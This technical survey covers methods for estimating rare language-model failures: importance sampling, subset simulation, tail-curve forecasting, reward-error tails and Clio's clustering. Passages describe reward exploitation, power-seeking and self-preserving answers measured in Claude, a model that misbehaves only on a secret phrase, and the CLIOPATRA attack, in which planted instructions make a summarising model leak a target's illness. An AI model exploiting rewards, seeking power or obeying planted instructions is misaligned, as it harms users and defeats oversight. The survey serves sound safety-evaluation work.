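With 100 equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. If 99 of the harmful responses instead have a weight of 0.0001 and one has a weight of 0.04, the estimate is still 0.0001, but the effective sample size is only 1.6. Without that one response, the estimate would fall to 0.00002.

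An estimate can be wrong even when the effective sample size is large, because the effective sample size reflects only the failures that turned up. Suppose the original model fails in two ways, each with a probability of 0.00005. The altered version fails in the first way in 20% of its responses and in the second only once in 100,000. In 500 responses, the first kind will appear about 100 times, with a weight of 0.00025 each, and there is a 99.5% chance that the second won't appear. If it doesn't, the estimate will be about half the true value, with an effective sample size of about 100. In the remaining 0.5% of tests, a response with a weight of 5 will push the estimate to about 0.01, a hundred times the true value. Yang and colleagues use the effective sample size to monitor their method, but warn that observed weights can't guarantee that the sample covers failures nobody has seen.

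Drawing some responses from the original model limits how large any weight can be. If a tenth of the responses come from that model, no weight can exceed 10. But in a sample of 500, one harmful response with a weight of 10 would still add two percentage points to the estimate.

Judge errors can also distort the estimate more than in an ordinary test. In the example with 500 responses, the harmless ones have an average weight of about 1.25, because the original model writes harmless responses more often than the altered version does. If the judge wrongly flags one of them, the estimate rises by about 1.25/500 = 0.0025, which is 25 times the true failure probability. A person should therefore read every flagged response that has a large weight.

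### Sampling from an altered model

To build their estimator, Angell and colleagues weakened the target model's safeguards without retraining it, then searched for settings that made harmful responses common while keeping the altered model close to the original. Stronger alterations produced more harmful responses but also made the two models differ more, which made the estimate noisier.

They report that the method matches direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and that 500 responses are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method also worked on harmless questions that invite flattery or made-up facts. The reduction was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

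The researchers checked their estimates against direct counts from 10,000 responses per request, but these counts are unreliable for the rarest failures. At a rate of one in 10,000, a typical count is one failure, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.00025% to 0.056%. The researchers also left out requests with a direct count of zero. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the estimates are accurate for failure probabilities around 1%, but weak evidence for probabilities of one in 10,000 or less. For one request, they estimated Phi-4's failure probability at five in a trillion, which is too low to check by sampling.

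The method requires access to the model's weights (its internal parameters), so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models. Tuning the altered version also requires some harmful responses, which may be hard to get if the behaviour is very rare.

Yang and colleagues avoid this last requirement by training the altered version with a separate signal that points towards the failure. The signal can be broader than the failure, as long as it covers every way the failure can happen. Suppose the failure is an agent gaining elevated permissions and then deleting important data. A signal that favours any deletion command covers every such case, and the unsuccessful attempts it also produces only waste samples. A signal that missed one way of deleting data could leave part of the failure probability out of the estimate.

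The researchers tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a Gemma 2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters. For events defined by which tokens appear in the text, with probabilities below one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even when training was counted. On GPT-2, with 128 responses per estimate, 95% of estimates for events this rare were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability. The test is more trustworthy than a comparison with 10,000 responses because the researchers chose events whose probabilities they could verify independently. However, a token appearing is a much simpler event than a harmful answer, and both models are tiny by current standards.

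### Forecasting the worst unseen prompt

With cheap estimates for many prompts, an evaluator can also forecast how bad the worst new prompt will be. Angell and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a failure probability above τ as

1 − (share of tested prompts at or below τ)ⁿ.

If 1% of the tested prompts fail more than a tenth of the time, the chance of meeting at least one such prompt among 100 new ones is 63%.

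They tried this on 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% of them to forecast the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. The test was fairly easy because they apparently split the rewordings at random, which would have put versions of most requests in both groups. The formula uses only the failure probabilities already measured, so for any τ above the highest of these, it forecasts a chance of zero however many new prompts arrive. Forecasting above that point requires fitting a curve to the tail.

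### Low-probability estimation

In 2024, Wu and Hilton studied a simpler version of the problem, which they call low-probability estimation. The evaluator specifies a probability distribution over inputs and a yes-or-no property of the output, then estimates how often the property holds when it is too rare to show up in a random sample. The randomness comes from the prompts, because the model always picks its most likely next token.

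They used three small models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code. The rare event was the model producing one particular token next. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so direct sampling would usually find nothing.

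Two of the methods used importance sampling, shifting the inputs towards those likely to produce the token. Two others, which the researchers call activation extrapolation, did not search for such inputs. The better of these recorded the model's internal values just before it chose a token and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real records can yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to include very rare events.

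Importance sampling gave more accurate estimates than activation extrapolation. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that activation extrapolation can also give biased results, because it treats the two parts as independent when they are only uncorrelated.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling doesn't work if nobody can find an input that causes the failure. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a random-looking string computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. An AI system that behaves badly only when it sees a particular secret phrase would be similarly hard to catch by searching. Extrapolation is still far from handling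 such a case, since the researchers acknowledge that the single-token outputs they study are unrealistic.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe version of the model, but without weighting its responses. In their 2026 post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (a rollout is one sampled response), they blend the two versions' scores for each possible next token. A setting α controls the blend, from 0 for the less safe version to 1 for the original. They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at several values of α, then extrapolate to α = 1 to estimate how often the original complies.

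The extrapolation relies on a pattern observed in Qwen 3 4B, a small open model. When compliance was below about 50%, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as α rose. If the blend complies 10% of the time at α = 0.7, 1% at 0.8 and 0.1% at 0.9, extending the line to the original model at α = 1 gives 0.01%.

The factor of 30 in the title comes from a test of ranking. The researchers took HarmBench requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row and divided them into those it complied with at least once in 100,000 tries and those it never complied with. They measured how reliably each method gave higher estimates to the first group. Their method matched the reliability of direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses. But a method could overstate every probability tenfold and still get the same ranking score, so the test doesn't show how accurate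 the estimates are.

Pernice and Aranguri's method also beat importance sampling, but they drew the responses for that comparison from the unmodified less safe version. Angell and colleagues had tuned theirs to stay close to the original, which strongly affects the weights. The extrapolation avoids the problem of a few dominant weights, but it depends on the line staying straight where nobody can check it. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the pattern may not hold for other models.

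### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches a rare failure through a series of milder ones. Engineers have long used it to estimate how likely a structure is to fail, as Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *SCARCE*. It breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. For Model B,

P(100) = P(≥ 10) × P(≥ 20 given ≥ 10) × P(≥ 40 given ≥ 20) × P(100 given ≥ 40).

The four factors are 19.55%, 25.8%, 10.9% and 9.1%, and their product is 0.05%. Each is large enough to measure with a few hundred responses, if the evaluator can generate responses that reach the previous threshold.

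RareTrap, the method of Eshra and colleagues, does this by changing the prompts. It builds each prompt from a list of random numbers, so a small change to the numbers gives a related prompt. The procedure is:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random and score the responses.
2. Set a threshold at the score that the worst 100 responses reach.
3. Starting from each of those 100 prompts, make nine small random changes in turn. Keep a change if the new response still reaches the threshold, and otherwise count the previous prompt again. This gives a new set of 1,000.
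4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 100 responses in the set reach the target severity.

Each intermediate threshold contributes a factor of 0.1. If there are k of them and n of the last 1,000 responses reach the target, the estimate is

0.1ᵏ × n / 1,000.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target was a runaway response of at least 20,000 tokens. The procedure set thresholds at 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 335 of the last 1,000 responses reached the target. The estimate is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000 prompts. The procedure used 3,700 queries. Direct sampling with the same number of queries would have produced about one such response.

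Eshra and colleagues say that RareTrap needs as few as 200 evaluations, but this applies only to common behaviour. They begin with 200 prompts, and if at least 20 responses reach the target, they report that share and stop. This is ordinary sampling, and it was enough in 16 of the 40 tests on open models. Rarer behaviour took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations.

The estimates also depend heavily on how RareTrap builds its prompts. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B produced a runaway response 54.5% of the time when the prompts were based on its own vocabulary, but 0.93% of the time when they were based on another model's. The researchers therefore warn against treating the figures as deployment rates. For Claude, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the randomly drawn prompts.

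The averages of repeated RareTrap runs agreed with direct sampling in all four comparisons, but the researchers make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events. They also warn that tied scores can bias the result. The bias can be large when the judge is coarse, as with Model B. The cutoff for the worst tenth of its responses is a score of 10, but 19.55% of all responses score 10 or higher, and the formula would count this step as 10%. Doing the same at 20 and 40 would give a final estimate of 0.009%, less than a fifth of the true 0.05%. Multiplying by the observed share at each step would avoid this bias.

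Subset simulation needs a severity score that rises gradually towards the failure. Response length works, because a runaway response passes 1,000 tokens on its way to 20,000. Rudeness may not work for finding dangerous content, because a prompt that elicits slightly ruder replies isn't necessarily closer to eliciting a nerve-agent recipe. If the judge only outputs yes or no, the procedure has no intermediate thresholds to use.

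### Comparing the methods

| Method | Access needed | Randomness covered | Reported saving | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Model weights | Responses to a fixed prompt | 10–20 times fewer responses | Failures the altered model rarely produces |
| Yang and colleagues | Model weights | Responses to a fixed prompt | Over 800 times, for simple events below one in ten million | Failures the training signal overlooks |
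| Wu and Hilton, importance sampling | Model weights | Prompts | Not given as a multiple | Inputs the search doesn't find |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Token scores from two versions | Responses to a fixed prompt | Up to 30 times fewer responses, for ranking | A trend that bends |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts and responses only | Prompts; also responses for commercial models | Not given as a multiple | Tied scores and artificial prompts |

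The savings aren't comparable because they come from different tasks and are measured in different ways. For a developer with full access to a model, importance sampling is the best supported of these methods for harmful answers to known requests. An outside evaluator with only a chat interface could use subset simulation, but mainly for behaviour with a graded score.

An evaluator can better approximate the failure rate in ordinary use by sampling real prompts and estimating each one's failure probability. If the evaluator also oversamples risky prompts, each response's total weight is its prompt weight multiplied by its response weight. For example, a prompt weight of 0.02 and a response weight of 0.0005 give a total weight of 0.00001.

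### Storing weighted results

Severity scores from any of these methods can't be used to estimate rates without the weights. To draw a histogram, the evaluator adds up the weights in each bin and divides by the number of responses. In the example with 500 responses, this lowers the harmful bar from 20% to 0.01%. Percentiles and CVaR must also count each response according to its weight. RareTrap's results need weights too, because each of Claude's first 1,000 responses represents a thousandth of the prompt distribution, while each of the last 1,000 represents a millionth.

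The prompt weight and the response weight should have separate columns, so that someone can later recalculate the rate for a different mix of prompts. Storing the logarithms of p(y) and q(y) is also safer than storing the probabilities. If a response has 1,000 tokens with a typical probability of 0.3 each, its total probability is around 10⁻⁵²³, which standard software rounds to zero.

The evaluator also has to record the sampling distribution, including where the prompts came from, which altered version of the model wrote the responses, and the temperatures of the altered and original models. Temperature changes every token's probability, so weights calculated at one temperature are wrong for a product that runs at another.

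Reports should give the effective sample size next to every estimated rate, so that readers can distinguish a rate of 0.01% with an effective sample size of 100 from the same rate with an effective sample size of 1.6. Each threshold needs its own effective sample size, because a test might contain hundreds of moderately bad responses with similar weights while its estimate for the worst category depends on a single response. If a histogram stores the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares in each bin, anyone can calculate the effective sample size for any range of bins. Histograms from batches drawn from the same sampling distribution can still be merged by adding both sums.

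## Fitting a curve to the tail

An evaluator who has scored 10,000 responses can't count how many in a million would be worse than any of them. To estimate this, the evaluator can fit a curve to the most severe scores and extend it beyond the data. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that shows which curves are suitable. Engineers, financial analysts and environmental scientists have long used it for rare and damaging events.

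### Exceedances and the tail index

The average of many independent scores tends to follow a normal distribution, almost regardless of how the individual scores are distributed. Extreme value theory gives a similar result for the worst scores. *TailBooster* (2026) describes two ways to apply the theory. The block maxima method divides the data into blocks and keeps only the worst score in each. The peaks-over-threshold method keeps every score above a high threshold, so it doesn't discard the second-worst score in a bad block.

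The scores above the threshold are called exceedances. For most smooth distributions, the amounts by which they exceed a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

share of exceedances more than y above the threshold = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ stretches or shrinks the curve. The tail index ξ sets its shape, and there are three cases:

- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). The tail is exponential, so each further step up the scale cuts the remaining share by the same factor.
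- If ξ is above zero, the tail is heavy. The remaining share falls more and more slowly, like a power of the score.
- If ξ is below zero, the tail ends at a maximum, σ/|ξ| above the threshold.

Suppose that 1% of a model's responses are longer than 1,000 tokens, and that σ is 1,000 tokens. The number of longer responses per million depends on ξ as follows:

| Length | ξ = −0.5 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.5 |
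|---|---|---|---|
| Over 2,000 tokens | 2,500 | 3,679 | 4,444 |
| Over 6,000 tokens | 0 | 67 | 816 |
| Over 11,000 tokens | 0 | 0.5 | 278 |

The three curves differ by less than a factor of two at 2,000 tokens, but at 11,000 tokens the heavy-tailed curve predicts about 600 times as many responses as the exponential one. The curve with a negative ξ ends at 3,000 tokens. An evaluator who has seen few responses over 2,000 tokens can't easily tell which curve is right, but the forecast for very long responses depends almost entirely on which one they choose.

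The tail index also affects averages over the worst cases, such as CVaR. The average length of the responses over 1,000 tokens is 1,000 + σ/(1 − ξ), or 2,000 tokens when ξ is 0 and 3,000 when it is 0.5. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that this average is certain to be finite only if ξ is below 1. Above that, the sample average keeps growing as more data arrive.

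A low threshold leaves more exceedances to fit, but the generalised Pareto formula may not describe them well. Raising the threshold makes the formula more accurate but leaves fewer scores, so the estimate of ξ becomes noisier.

Models A and B are poorly suited to this method because their scores take only a few values. The method requires scores with many possible values, such as token counts, decimal scores from a classifier or per-prompt failure probabilities. It also requires the severe scores to continue the pattern of the milder ones. If a small test had missed B's five responses at 100, a curve fitted to the rest would not have indicated that such responses existed.

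### The Gumbel-tail method

Angell and colleagues' formula for the worst new prompt can't forecast a failure probability above the highest one measured. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had already proposed a way past that limit. Their Gumbel-tail method is named after the distribution that the highest scores follow when ξ is zero. It extrapolates over prompts, whereas SABER's Beta fit extrapolates over repeated tries at the same prompts. It works as follows:

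1. Estimate the failure probability p of each of m test prompts.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Rank the scores, and treat the i-th highest as the level that i in every m + 1 prompts reach.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten highest scores: log(share of prompts above ψ) = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in n exceeds, ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

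(The paper prints log n − b in the last formula, but the line before it implies a plus sign.)

The conversion in step 2 turns a failure probability of 0.01% into −2.22, 50% into 0.37 and 99% into 4.60. Because ψ rises without limit as p approaches 1, the forecast stays below 100% however far the evaluator extends the line.

Suppose a test shows that one prompt in 100 fails at least 0.01% of the time and one in 1,000 at least 0.1%. These rates are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, which here is 3/4:

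| One prompt in | Exponent | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.27 | 5.4% |

The measured rate rose tenfold from the first row to the second. If that pattern continued, the rate would be 10% for one prompt in 100,000, 100% for one in a million, and over 100% after that, which is impossible.

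The further a forecast extends beyond the test, the more it magnifies small errors in the test. If the measured rate for one prompt in 1,000 were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for one in 100,000 would be 5.9%. If it were 0.05%, the forecast would be 0.56%. Fitting the line to ten prompts instead of two makes it steadier, but the forecast still depends on the few most dangerous prompts the test happened to include.

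Extreme value theory allows for three types of tail, so it doesn't guarantee that the line is straight. Jones and colleagues assume the exponential type. They justify this by analogy with the training of language models, in which the logarithm of the model's average error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of the computing power increases. Searching through more prompts for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar pattern. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, so the case for the method depends on its results.

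### Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions involving ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained without refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

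Of the forecasts that went from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were.

They compared the method with a log-normal fit, which fits a normal distribution to all the ψ scores and reads the extremes from that. These are the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that a forecast was ten times too high or too low:

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
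|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen failure probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. The method is therefore usually close but occasionally very wrong, and Jones and colleagues don't give a margin of error that a developer could use to tell which case applies.

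The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. The log-normal fit does badly because it depends mostly on scores from ordinary prompts, which have little to do with the worst ones. Increasing the test from 100 prompts to 1,000 cut the Gumbel-tail method's average error by 0.68 powers of ten, but helped the log-normal fit only slightly with the worst prompt.

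Most of these results use a proxy for failure, which is the probability that the model would give one fixed sentence containing harmful information. The researchers could compute this in a single pass through the model instead of sampling responses, but it ignores every other way of giving the same information. For the second row of the table, they used the probability of one key word in that sentence, given the words before it. Angell and colleagues present their importance sampling as a remedy because it covers any harmful response.

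Direct sampling is a poor input for this method, because a prompt that never fails in 100 tries has an estimated probability of zero and therefore no ψ score. Jones and colleagues still tried direct sampling on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawing 100 responses per prompt, or 500 where failures were too rare. They counted a response as a failure if it contained a key word. The forecasts of the worst prompt were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 for assuming that no prompt was worse than the worst one in the test. When no test prompt failed more than half the time but a later one did, the method predicted this in 75% of cases.

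They also tested the method on ordinary use, with 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They measured how often each system prompt led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. When no system prompt in the test had made the model favour the bad answer, the Gumbel-tail forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 and the log-normal forecast by about 1.9. This task was easier than the misuse test because the probabilities were much larger. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it does when it can act.

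All these models date from 2024, and none of the worst-case forecasts went beyond 100,000 prompts. The researchers expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they could not check this. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, but real attackers change their prompts when a model refuses, and users find new purposes for a model after its release.

### When the line is wrong

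The method did worse in an independent test by Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They used real user prompts from WildChat marked as toxic, and counted a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven language models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050 others. The forecast was about 60 times too low, even though they had split the prompts into the two groups at random.

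Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions behind the forecast, one of which is that the line stays straight up to the scale of the deployment. The forecast will be too low if the true tail is heavier than exponential, and too high if it is lighter.

The other assumption is that the test contains the kinds of prompts that cause the worst failures. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 uses an unusual format that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of including no prompts in that format. The evaluator might then fit the line in the worked example and forecast a failure probability of 2.1% for the worst prompt in 100,000. But about 20 in every 100,000 prompts would make the model fail half the time. No method could predict this from the other prompts alone.

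Their analysis also helps explain why the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were more often too high than too low. The method treats the worst of 1,000 test prompts as a one-in-1,001 prompt. Its true rarity varies by chance, but the average on a logarithmic scale is about one in 1,780. The method therefore assumes that such dangerous prompts are more common than they are, and the extended line rises too fast. Other ways of assigning ranks remove this bias but not the random error.

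In the WildChat test, the underestimates were large enough to outweigh this upward bias, so a developer can't assume that the method's errors will be overestimates.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that the line fits better. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test group and a large deployment group, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. This training could make the model easier to forecast by making it more dangerous, so they applied the training signal only where it would lower a prompt's risk. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, the method cut the squared error on new prompts by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible typically cut the error by a factor of 3.3. The training covers only the kinds of prompts in the large set, so it gives little reason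 to trust forecasts about kinds missing from that set.

### Comparing the tail indices of two models

Zhou used the same theory to compare Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo, with 30,000 toxicity scores from Detoxify for each model. Two models with the same mean and CVaR but different ξ would show that ξ measures something the mean and CVaR don't.

Before the full runs, Zhou fixed five checks that a pair of models must pass:

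1. Their mean scores are practically the same.
2. Their CVaRs over the worst tenth are practically the same.
3. Each model has enough exceedances, with a minimum of 500.
4. A goodness-of-fit test doesn't reject the generalised Pareto formula for either model.
5. For both models, the estimate of ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentage points.

For the first two checks, the whole confidence interval for the difference between the models must lie within a narrow band around zero. A non-significant result isn't enough, because a small test often misses a real difference. A pair that passes all five checks counts as different in ξ only if the two estimates differ by more than 0.10 and their confidence intervals don't overlap.

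The required number of exceedances comes from a standard formula for the random error in ξ. For each model, it is at least

2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × (1 + ξ)² / (Δξ)²,

where Δξ is the smallest difference worth detecting. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. With ξ near zero, the formula becomes 15.7/(Δξ)², so detecting a difference of 0.10 takes 1,570 exceedances per model. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, that means 31,400 responses, slightly more than the 30,000 Zhou collected. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take four times as many.

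The actual rule is stricter than this formula assumes. In Zhou's simulations with about 1,500 exceedances, the rule detected a true difference of 0.15 about 90% of the time, but a difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time.

### Three false positives

Each of the last three checks revealed a problem with a result that an analyst might otherwise have published. The first such result came from Zhou's 2,000-prompt pilot on Qwen. With noise in the inputs, the estimate of ξ rose from 0.69 to 0.97, and the goodness-of-fit test did not reject the fit. But each condition had only 100 exceedances, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.26, almost as large as the difference. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916.

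The second false positive came from the ceiling on Detoxify's scores. The scores can't exceed 1, so their tail can't go on forever. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, however, the fits gave values of ξ between about 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails. The goodness-of-fit test rejected three of the four fits. When Zhou raised the threshold for Mistral-Nemo to the 99th percentile, the estimate fell to −1.01. A value of −1 describes scores spread evenly up to a maximum, so the fit was reflecting the ceiling.

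Converting the scores to logits removed the ceiling, and the four models' estimates of ξ at the 99th percentile then ranged from −0.18 to just below zero, with no rejected fits. The completions had not changed, so ξ depends on the scoring scale as well as the model. Any transformation that stretches the top of the scale can change ξ, so two values are comparable only if they come from the same scale.

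The third false positive depended on the choice of threshold. Zhou compared the models on the logit scale at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. At the 97th percentile alone, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B passed the other four checks, and their estimates of ξ differed by 0.139, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. But Qwen's estimate had a standard deviation of 0.168 over a wide range of thresholds, which is more than the difference between the models. An analyst who tried only the 97th percentile would have missed this, so Zhou recommends plotting ξ against the threshold instead of reporting one value.

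### One matched pair

None of the six pairs showed a difference in ξ that met all the requirements. Five of them differed too much in mean or CVaR to count, so the result depends on one pair, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, and doesn't show that ξ is useless for language models. The two models' ξ estimates differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

Even this comparison was weaker than the design intended. Zhou chose the threshold, the 99th percentile, after seeing the fits. It leaves about 300 exceedances per model, fewer than the protocol's minimum of 500. By the sample-size formula, 300 exceedances are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 or more. The stability check can't be completed at this threshold because it extends two percentage points higher, past the end of the data.

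Zhou also rescored the completions by how improbable they were under another language model. These scores have no ceiling, but the goodness-of-fit test rejected the formula for every model at each threshold reported. The highest scores came from unrelated oddities such as code fragments, website boilerplate and stray end markers. One smooth curve can't be expected to describe such a mixture.

The study covers four small models, one collection of prompts and two ways of scoring, and Zhou doesn't claim that the generalised Pareto distribution is unsuitable for evaluating language models. So far the checks have confirmed a real difference only in simulated data, so nobody knows how often they would reject a genuine finding in actual model data. Zhou considers the CVaR-based comparisons of Nitsure and colleagues the better choice for this toxicity test.

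### Forecasting a level or estimating a shape

Zhou's negative result doesn't contradict the Gumbel-tail forecasts. Zhou estimated ξ from the toxicity of single completions to tell models apart. Jones and colleagues fitted per-prompt failure probabilities to predict one high value. They never estimated ξ, because they assumed it was zero by fitting a straight line on their scale. A forecast can be useful even when it is off by a factor of five, but an error of 0.1 in ξ is enough to ruin a comparison between two models.

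Zhou's logit-scale estimates concern different scores on a different scale, so they offer little support for the straight line here, even though they are close to zero. The number of exceedances needed to estimate ξ precisely is more relevant. With ten, as in the Gumbel-tail method, the standard error is roughly 0.3, so the data can hardly show whether the line is straight or curved.

The worked example shows how much this matters. The following curves all pass through the two measured points, 0.01% for one prompt in 100 and 0.1% for one in 1,000:

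| ξ of the ψ scores | Forecast for one prompt in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.38% |
| 0 (straight line) | 2.1% |
| 0.3 | 29% |

A developer might release a model whose worst prompt fails 0.38% of the time but not one whose worst prompt fails 29% of the time. Assuming ξ is zero avoids a very noisy estimate but hides this uncertainty, so a developer who uses the method should report forecasts for several values of ξ. Holding back part of the test data also helps, for instance by forecasting the worst of 10,000 prompts from 1,000 of them, though this checks the line only within the range of the data.

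### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The tail index also matters in training. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, which scores responses according to what people are likely to prefer. Its scores contain errors, so developers also penalise the chat model for moving away from its original version. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are.

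Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail if the reward errors are heavy-tailed. A trained model can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, yet be no more useful than the original. They define a tail as heavy if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential, which includes the tails of some distributions with a ξ of zero, such as the log-normal.

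Suppose the original model produces a response with a reward above t with probability 1/t³, and these high rewards are entirely due to errors. If training raises that probability to 1/t, such responses add at least about 1 to the average reward. The KL divergence from the original model is about 0.013 when t is 1,000 and 0.00003 when t is a million, so exploiting more extreme errors requires less divergence. If the original probability is e^(−t) instead, the KL divergence stays close to 1 however large t becomes, and the KL penalty works as intended.

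Kwa and colleagues then looked at the rewards from two small open reward models. For ordinary text generated by a chat model, the rewards looked roughly normal, so the tail was light. For random strings of tokens, the result from one of the reward models was ambiguous, partly because the estimate of the tail index changed with the threshold. A search for high-reward strings found none extreme enough to outweigh the penalty, but it covered a tiny fraction of all possible strings. Light tails aren't a complete safeguard, because the proof that they lead to good outcomes assumes that the errors are unrelated to the true quality of the response, which seems false in practice.

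Capping the reward would prevent this failure. Kwa and colleagues warn that it can cause another if the real stakes are heavy-tailed, as in finance, because a trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to prevent a large loss from becoming an enormous one.

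## Summaries of the texts and what safety reports publish

A severity score measures only how harmful a response is. Model B's five responses that scored 100 could be five versions of the same recipe or five unrelated kinds of harm. Someone can read five responses to find out, but not 10,000, so developers also condense the texts by grouping similar ones, sorting them into fixed categories, or having a model write a summary.

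### How Clio groups conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to learn how people use its Claude models without having staff read the conversations. It works as follows:

1. A small model summarises each conversation in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. Another model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
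3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k clusters by assigning each one to the nearest of k centres.
4. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
5. A larger model reads 50 random summaries from each remaining cluster, along with 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
6. A model checks the descriptions and removes any that could identify a person or a small organisation.
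7. Claude arranges the clusters under broader headings, with a few dozen at the top.

At 2024 prices, a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

A single severe conversation can be lost at several of these steps. The summary of a long conversation sometimes leaves out a topic, although staff who checked 200 summaries found that the model usually kept the more harmful requests. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so an unusual one joins the nearest. If that cluster has 1,000 conversations, the unusual one has only a 5% chance of being among the 50 whose summaries the larger model reads. Even if it is, the model's instructions are to write a title that reflects most of the summaries, not just one or two.

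Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. In their main test, Clio put 94% of 19,476 invented conversations under the right one of 20 topics, and in a similar test with harmful topics it put 84% under the right one. The topics averaged about a thousand conversations each, so these results show that Clio can recover common topics but provide little evidence about isolated cases.

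### Why clusters have a minimum size

The minimum cluster size protects privacy, because a cluster made up of one account's conversations describes what one person did, even if it doesn't name them. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw texts contained information that could identify a person or a small group, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The paper doesn't give the minimum. It also withholds the number of clusters, because someone could use that number to work out how much coordinated abuse would escape notice.

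A minimum cluster size doesn't guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio. The attack added fake conversations that resembled a target's, stopping one short of the minimum, so Clio kept the cluster only if the target's real conversation joined it. The fake conversations also contained instructions that led the larger model to reveal the target's details. In tests with invented medical conversations, the attack extracted the target's illness in up to 65% of cases.

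Annamalai and colleagues argue that such systems need formal privacy guarantees. The best-known kind, differential privacy, limits how much any one conversation can change the output. But a summary with this guarantee can't reliably report a single severe conversation, because it has to look nearly the same whether or not that conversation was included.

Anthropic deals with this conflict by running Clio separately for safety investigations. These runs have no minimum cluster size and no final privacy check, but only a few authorised staff can see the results and link them to accounts. One run found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation. Clustering can therefore reveal harm that doesn't show up in the severity score of any one response.

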